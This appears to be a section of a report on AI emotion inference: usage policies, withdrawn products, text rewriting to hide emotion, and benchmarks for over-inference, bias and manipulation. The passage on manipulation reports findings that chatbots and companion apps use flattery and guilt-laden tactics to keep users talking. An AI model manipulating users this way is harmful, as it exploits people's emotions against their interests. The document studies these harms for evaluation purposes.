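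Most purpose limits are written rules, which a company can apply even where the law doesn't require them. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements* lists the EU ban on inferring emotions at work and in education. The company's general usage policies, which ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Usage Policies* dates to 29 October 2025, contain the same restriction. An American employer that inferred its workers' emotions could therefore break OpenAI's rules even if it broke no law.

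In a passage about law enforcement, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* says the company still restricts surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring. An older Anthropic policy banned products that use deceptive techniques "with the intent of causing emotional harm". Because this rule depends on intent, like the EU's ban on purposeful manipulation, it may miss tactics that a chatbot learned in training.

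Usage policies are also hard to enforce. An employer who asks a chatbot to summarise a meeting can add a question about who seemed unhappy, and the provider may not notice. If the employer runs a downloaded model on its own computers, the model's developer cannot see the question.

### Withdrawn products and voluntary standards

HireVue and Microsoft have both withdrawn emotion or face analysis. HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing candidates' faces in its video interviews, after EPIC complained to the US Federal Trade Commission. The company said that visual analysis added little to its analysis of candidates' words, which it continued. In June 2022, Microsoft announced that its Face service would no longer infer emotions. It cited disagreement among scientists about what emotions are, doubts about whether the inferences held across groups, and privacy. Existing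 customers had a year to stop using the feature, and Microsoft kept some of the technology for an app that helps blind people.

These decisions removed products that worked badly, including one that rated Black basketball players as more contemptuous than white players. They had less effect on the market as a whole. Amazon's Rekognition was still available for the British railway trial, and two years after Microsoft's announcement, OpenAI demonstrated a general model that described a man's mood from his face.

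Voluntary guidance is meant to influence products before they are sold. Mohammad's ethics sheet lists 50 considerations for builders and buyers, starting with whether a task is worth automating and then covering data, methods, evaluation, privacy and effects on social groups. Its most practical recommendation is that builders state what their system measures, which would make it harder to sell a system that predicts observers' opinions as one that detects feelings. Latif and colleagues point out that the sheet leaves out deliberate attacks, in which someone makes a tiny change to an image or recording so that the system outputs the wrong emotion.

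IEEE 7014-2024, a standard from the engineers' association IEEE, covers "emulated empathy", its term for technology that identifies, responds to or simulates emotional states. It gives companies shared practices for designing and using this technology. Compliance is optional unless a buyer, such as a hospital or public body, requires it of suppliers. There is little evidence so far on whether following the standard reduces harm.

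### Rewriting text to hide emotion

People can also try to remove the emotion from a message before anyone analyses it. Soumik, Hasan and Shahid (2025), in *Evaluating Apple Intelligence's Writing Tools for Privacy*, tested whether Apple's built-in writing tools could do this, although Apple had designed them to improve prose. They tested the Rewrite, Concise, Professional and Friendly options.

The researchers took 40 texts for each emotion from two collections, one of tweets in six categories and one of everyday dialogues in seven, including "neutral". Apple provided no way to automate the tools, so the researchers ran all 520 texts through the four options by hand. Seven models then inferred the emotion in each version. Five were smaller models with extra training on the same collections. The other two, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, received only a prompt. The table gives their accuracy in per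 cent, averaged here across the emotion categories.

| Texts and models | Original | Rewrite | Concise | Professional | Friendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, five trained models | 97 | 67 | 76 | 48 | 49 |
| Tweets, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 | 66 | 44 | 44 | 44 | 45 |
| Dialogues, five trained models | 88 | 75 | 77 | 46 | 47 |
| Dialogues, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 | 83 | 65 | 62 | 61 | 54 |

The Professional and Friendly tools cut the trained models' accuracy roughly in half. The models still did about three times as well as guessing, which would be right 17% of the time for the tweets and 14% for the dialogues. The protection also depended on the emotion. After the Friendly tool rewrote the dialogues, the trained models recognised anger only 14% to 35% of the time, but happiness 82% to 94% of the time. The tool may just make everyone sound cheerful, which would lead to a wrong label on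 an angry customer's record rather than keep the customer's emotions private.

The experiment probably exaggerates the protection. Some of the texts came from the five smaller models' training data, so these models may have memorised the originals and lost that advantage once the wording changed. They had also not been trained on rewritten text, but an employer who knew that staff used Apple's tools could run labelled texts through the same tools and train a model on the results.

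GPT-4o's accuracy was identical for all four tools in five of the six tweet categories, even though Concise changes a text much less than Friendly does. This suggests a problem with the data or the scoring. Some of the labels are also doubtful, such as "angry" for a tweet about no longer feeling cold.

Sometimes the tools made a feeling more obvious. Friendly changed "anger at the end of a telephone call" to "a surge of rage", and it added embarrassment to a message whose author had only denied feeling humiliated. When the tools did hide a feeling, they hid it from every reader, including friends. "I feel mad that you grabbed the toy" became "I was really looking forward to playing with that toy", which might leave a friend unaware that they owed an apology. Rewriting therefore makes more sense for a complaint to an insurer than for a message to someone close.

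People would probably struggle to remove emotional language from their writing without software. In *Beyond PII* (2025), participants tried to rewrite comments so that a model could no longer infer personal details such as marital status. ChatGPT was the most effective at this and kept the meaning largely intact, while participants' own rewrites strayed furthest from the original meaning. But using ChatGPT requires sending it the original text. Apple's smaller model avoids this for simple requests by running on the device, though harder requests go to Apple's servers. Removing emotional language also leaves the events in place. After Shu and colleagues took the emotion words out of posts, GPT-4o could often still infer a feeling from the remaining text.

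### What common benchmarks reward

Buyers and regulators of emotion inference systems will want to know how the systems score on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of examples with agreed answers. Most emotion benchmarks measure agreement with annotators and report it as accuracy or an F1 score.

Those averages can hide serious faults. *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) tested four older models on three sets of dialogues. On two of these, the models had a respectable weighted F1 of 0.60 to 0.75, but they did not reliably recognise fear or disgust. Weighted F1 counts common labels more heavily. Macro F1 counts every label equally, which makes such failures more visible, but it does not show which emotions a model overuses. *Chiaroscuro for Emotions* (2026) tested seven models on 1,000 sentences without explicit emotional cues, and GPT-5.5 came first with a macro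 F1 of 67.3 out of 100. It found 95.9% of the cases of relief, but only 42.2% of its relief labels were correct, so it used that label about 2.3 times as often as the human annotators did. It also missed four-fifths of the cases of joy, mostly by labelling them as relief.

A benchmark can't measure a model's restraint if the model has to choose an emotion. The experiment by Shu and colleagues on models' internal features, for example, had no "neutral" option. Other benchmarks penalize refusals. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) counts any answer that names no class, or more than one, as an error. GPT-6 Luna gave such an answer only 9 times in 50,532 requests. Iyer and colleagues also marked as wrong any answer that matched none of their labels. Both rules are reasonable for comparing classifiers, but a developer who trains a model to score well under them will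 teach it to guess.

### Tests for over-inference

The simplest test is to give a model texts that contain no emotion and count how often it reports some. In *SEER*, Sampath, Aran and Mower Provost (2025) asked 14 open models to mark the exact words that express emotion in transcripts of natural speech. In the first task, every sentence was emotional, and the best model, Qwen3-32B, reached an F1 of 0.67. The second task used five-sentence passages, and 42.5% of the sentences were neutral. No model scored above 0.41, compared with 0.51 for the best human annotator on each passage. The main reason for the drop was that models marked emotion in up to half of the neutral sentences, an error the first task could not reveal because it had no neutral sentences.

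Other tests have also found that models over-read emotion. In *CHEER-Ekman* (2025), Llama 3.1 70B had to decide whether sentences mentioning the body expressed an emotion, and 93.3% of its errors were false positives. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, a general model without special training predicted how customers would feel next. About half the correct answers were "neutral", but the general model chose "neutral" much less often than models trained for the task did.

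The labels in *SEER* came from two student annotators, so that test measures a model's restraint against observers' judgments. A stricter test would use texts whose writers say they felt nothing in particular. Troiano and colleagues built a suitable collection, crowd-enVENT, by asking people to describe events from their own lives that had made them feel a given emotion, or none. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings* (2025) reports that it contains 6,600 descriptions, 1,200 of which were also labeled by five readers each. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that about 500 of the 6,600 describe events without emotion.

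Researchers have mostly used the collection for other purposes. *GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective* (2024) used it to test whether GPT-4 interprets events more like an outside observer than like the person involved. Shu and colleagues used only the texts about six emotions, which excluded the ones most useful for testing restraint. One weakness of the emotionless descriptions is that people wrote them on request, so they may be plainer than the messages that models usually over-read.

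Video and sound need a different test, because models describe them in free text. *EmotionHallucer* (2025) asked 38 models pairs of yes-or-no questions, one accurate and one containing an invented detail, and found substantial problems in most of them. *Multi-Faceted Evaluation and Mitigation of Emotion Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Zeng, Song and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models write freely about videos. It split each description into separate claims, such as "her gaze is averted" or "she feels ashamed", and used an automatic judge to check each claim against the evidence. The emotion hallucination rate is the share of all claims that are unsupported.

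Qwen3-VL-30B had the lowest rate of unsupported claims, at 14.9%, and Otter, an older model, had the highest, at 42.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 18.0% and GPT-4o 24.4%. Models built for emotion did worse than the best general ones, with AffectGPT at 32.4% and Emotion-LLaMA at 35.6%. For Qwen3-VL-30B, 6.1% of claims about what could be seen, such as a smile, were unsupported, compared with 18.3% of claims about feelings, such as happiness, and the reasoning behind them. The judge checked only whether the video supported a claim, so a supported claim can still be wrong about the person.

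### How the scoring rule changes the result

In an invented example, a tester gives a system 100 texts whose writers felt nothing in particular. The system labels 60 "neutral", names an emotion for 30 and abstains on 10. Its builders then make it more cautious, so that it abstains on 20 of the 30 texts it had wrongly labelled. The totals are now 60 "neutral", 10 with an emotion and 30 abstentions.

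| Scoring rule | First version | Cautious version |
|---|---|---|
| Abstaining counts as an error | 60% | 60% |
| Abstaining counts as correct | 70% | 90% |
| Abstentions are left out | 67% | 86% |
| 1 point for "neutral", 0 for abstaining, −1 for an emotion | 30 points | 50 points |
| The same, but −4 for an emotion | −60 points | 20 points |

The cautious version makes a third as many false attributions but gets no credit for this under the first rule, which *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* uses for answers without a class. The second rule gives it a lot of credit, but would also give a score of 100% to a system that abstained on everything. The third rule is fair only if the tester also reports coverage, which fell from 90% to 70%.

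The last two rules let the tester decide how bad a false attribution is. If an answer earns 1 point when right and loses *c* points when wrong, a system with probability *p* of being right gains by answering only when

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

The system should answer when it is more than 50% sure if the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, and only when it is more than 80% sure if the penalty is 4. A music app could reasonably use a penalty of 1, while a system that advises a doctor might need a penalty of 4 or higher.

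No scoring rule is enough on its own, because a system that always answered "neutral" would get full marks on these 100 texts. The tester also needs texts whose authors did feel something, and should report the two results separately, because a combined score would let a system offset wrongly detected feelings by detecting more real ones.

### Tests for group bias

The usual test for group bias uses pairs of texts that differ only in a marker of group membership. A well-known example is the Equity Evaluation Corpus, which Svetlana Kiritchenko and Mohammad released in 2018. It contains 8,640 English sentences built from templates, such as "Alonzo feels angry" and "Adam feels angry", where the first name is more common among Black Americans and the second among white Americans. Most of the 219 systems they tested tended to score emotions as more intense in sentences about one race or gender,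 although the average differences were small.

Kamruzzaman and colleagues used the same principle to compare racial groups, but with real events instead of templates. The strength of this design is that nobody needs to know the correct emotion, because only the marker can change the answer.

That is also its main weakness. A system that called everyone angry would pass, so testers also need to measure its errors against people's own reports. Swapping a name also doesn't test dialect, which caused the false anger that Dorn and colleagues found. Testing dialect would require speakers of both varieties to write matching versions of a message and confirm that the feeling was the same. Persona prompts can't replace this, because they change whom the model imitates rather than how the writer expresses a feeling.

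### Tests for manipulation

Most safety tests score a model's reply to a single message. *DarkBench*, a benchmark from 2025, uses 660 such prompts to look for manipulative design, including flattery and attempts to keep the user talking, and found some form of it in about 48% of replies. Single replies are easy to test, but even a rare problem can become likely over many replies. If 1% of a chatbot's replies were manipulative and they occurred at random, a person who received 200 replies would have an 87% chance of seeing at least one.

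Other harms emerge only over the course of a conversation, so Ifländer and colleagues want tests of whole conversations. They cite a review of 144 open safety datasets, the vast majority of which cover dangerous, toxic, biased or private content, and hardly any of which cover emotional harm. Training overlooks these harms too, because the people who rate a chatbot's replies usually judge them one at a time and tend to reward warmth and agreement.

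Testers can use simulated or real users. De Freitas and colleagues used both when they had GPT-4o say goodbye to companion apps and then tried the apps' tactics on people. A simulated user can hold thousands of identical conversations, and nobody gets hurt if the chatbot encourages a delusion. But a simulated user doesn't get lonely or regret a purchase, so testers can use it to study what a chatbot says but not how the replies affect people. Studying those effects requires real users, who need to agree to take part, which Facebook's users had no real chance to do.

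Asking people whether a chatbot manipulated them will also miss some cases, because they may not notice that it has changed them. A better experiment would run for months, randomly assign people to chatbots with or without emotion inference, and also measure things that don't depend on their opinion of the chatbot, such as spending, sleep and time with friends. It would be slow and expensive, and companies often replace their models before such an experiment could finish.

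### When a better test makes a better emotion reader

Research on these tests can also improve the systems under test. Zeng and colleagues used their measure of false claims to correct models while the models were generating text, which lowered the total hallucination rate by 3.27% to 11.85% and improved emotion prediction. Shu and colleagues studied why models mistake disgust for anger, then adjusted the responsible features to improve recognition overall. The rewritten texts from the Apple experiment could help people hide their feelings, but they are also the training data an attacker would need to detect those feelings.

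Like any gain in accuracy, these improvements help people who would otherwise be misread, but they also help employers looking for hidden resentment. First-party labels worsen this problem because they are the best material both for exposing a system's errors and for training it to infer what people actually feel.

Keeping the test data private would help. An independent auditor could hold the texts, run each company's system on them and publish only the error rates. But outsiders could spot the odd results in the Apple experiment only because the researchers had published their full tables. A compromise is to publish the method and detailed results while restricting access to the texts.

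Some tests carry much less of this risk because they reward a system for not bringing up emotions. A tester could give a chatbot messages from people who were hiding a feeling the tester knows about, ask it to fix the grammar, and count how often it mentions the feeling. A company could improve its chatbot's score by teaching it to stick to the task, without making it better at reading people. Bagdon and colleagues' dataset, which records both what writers felt and what they chose to express, would be a good place to start.
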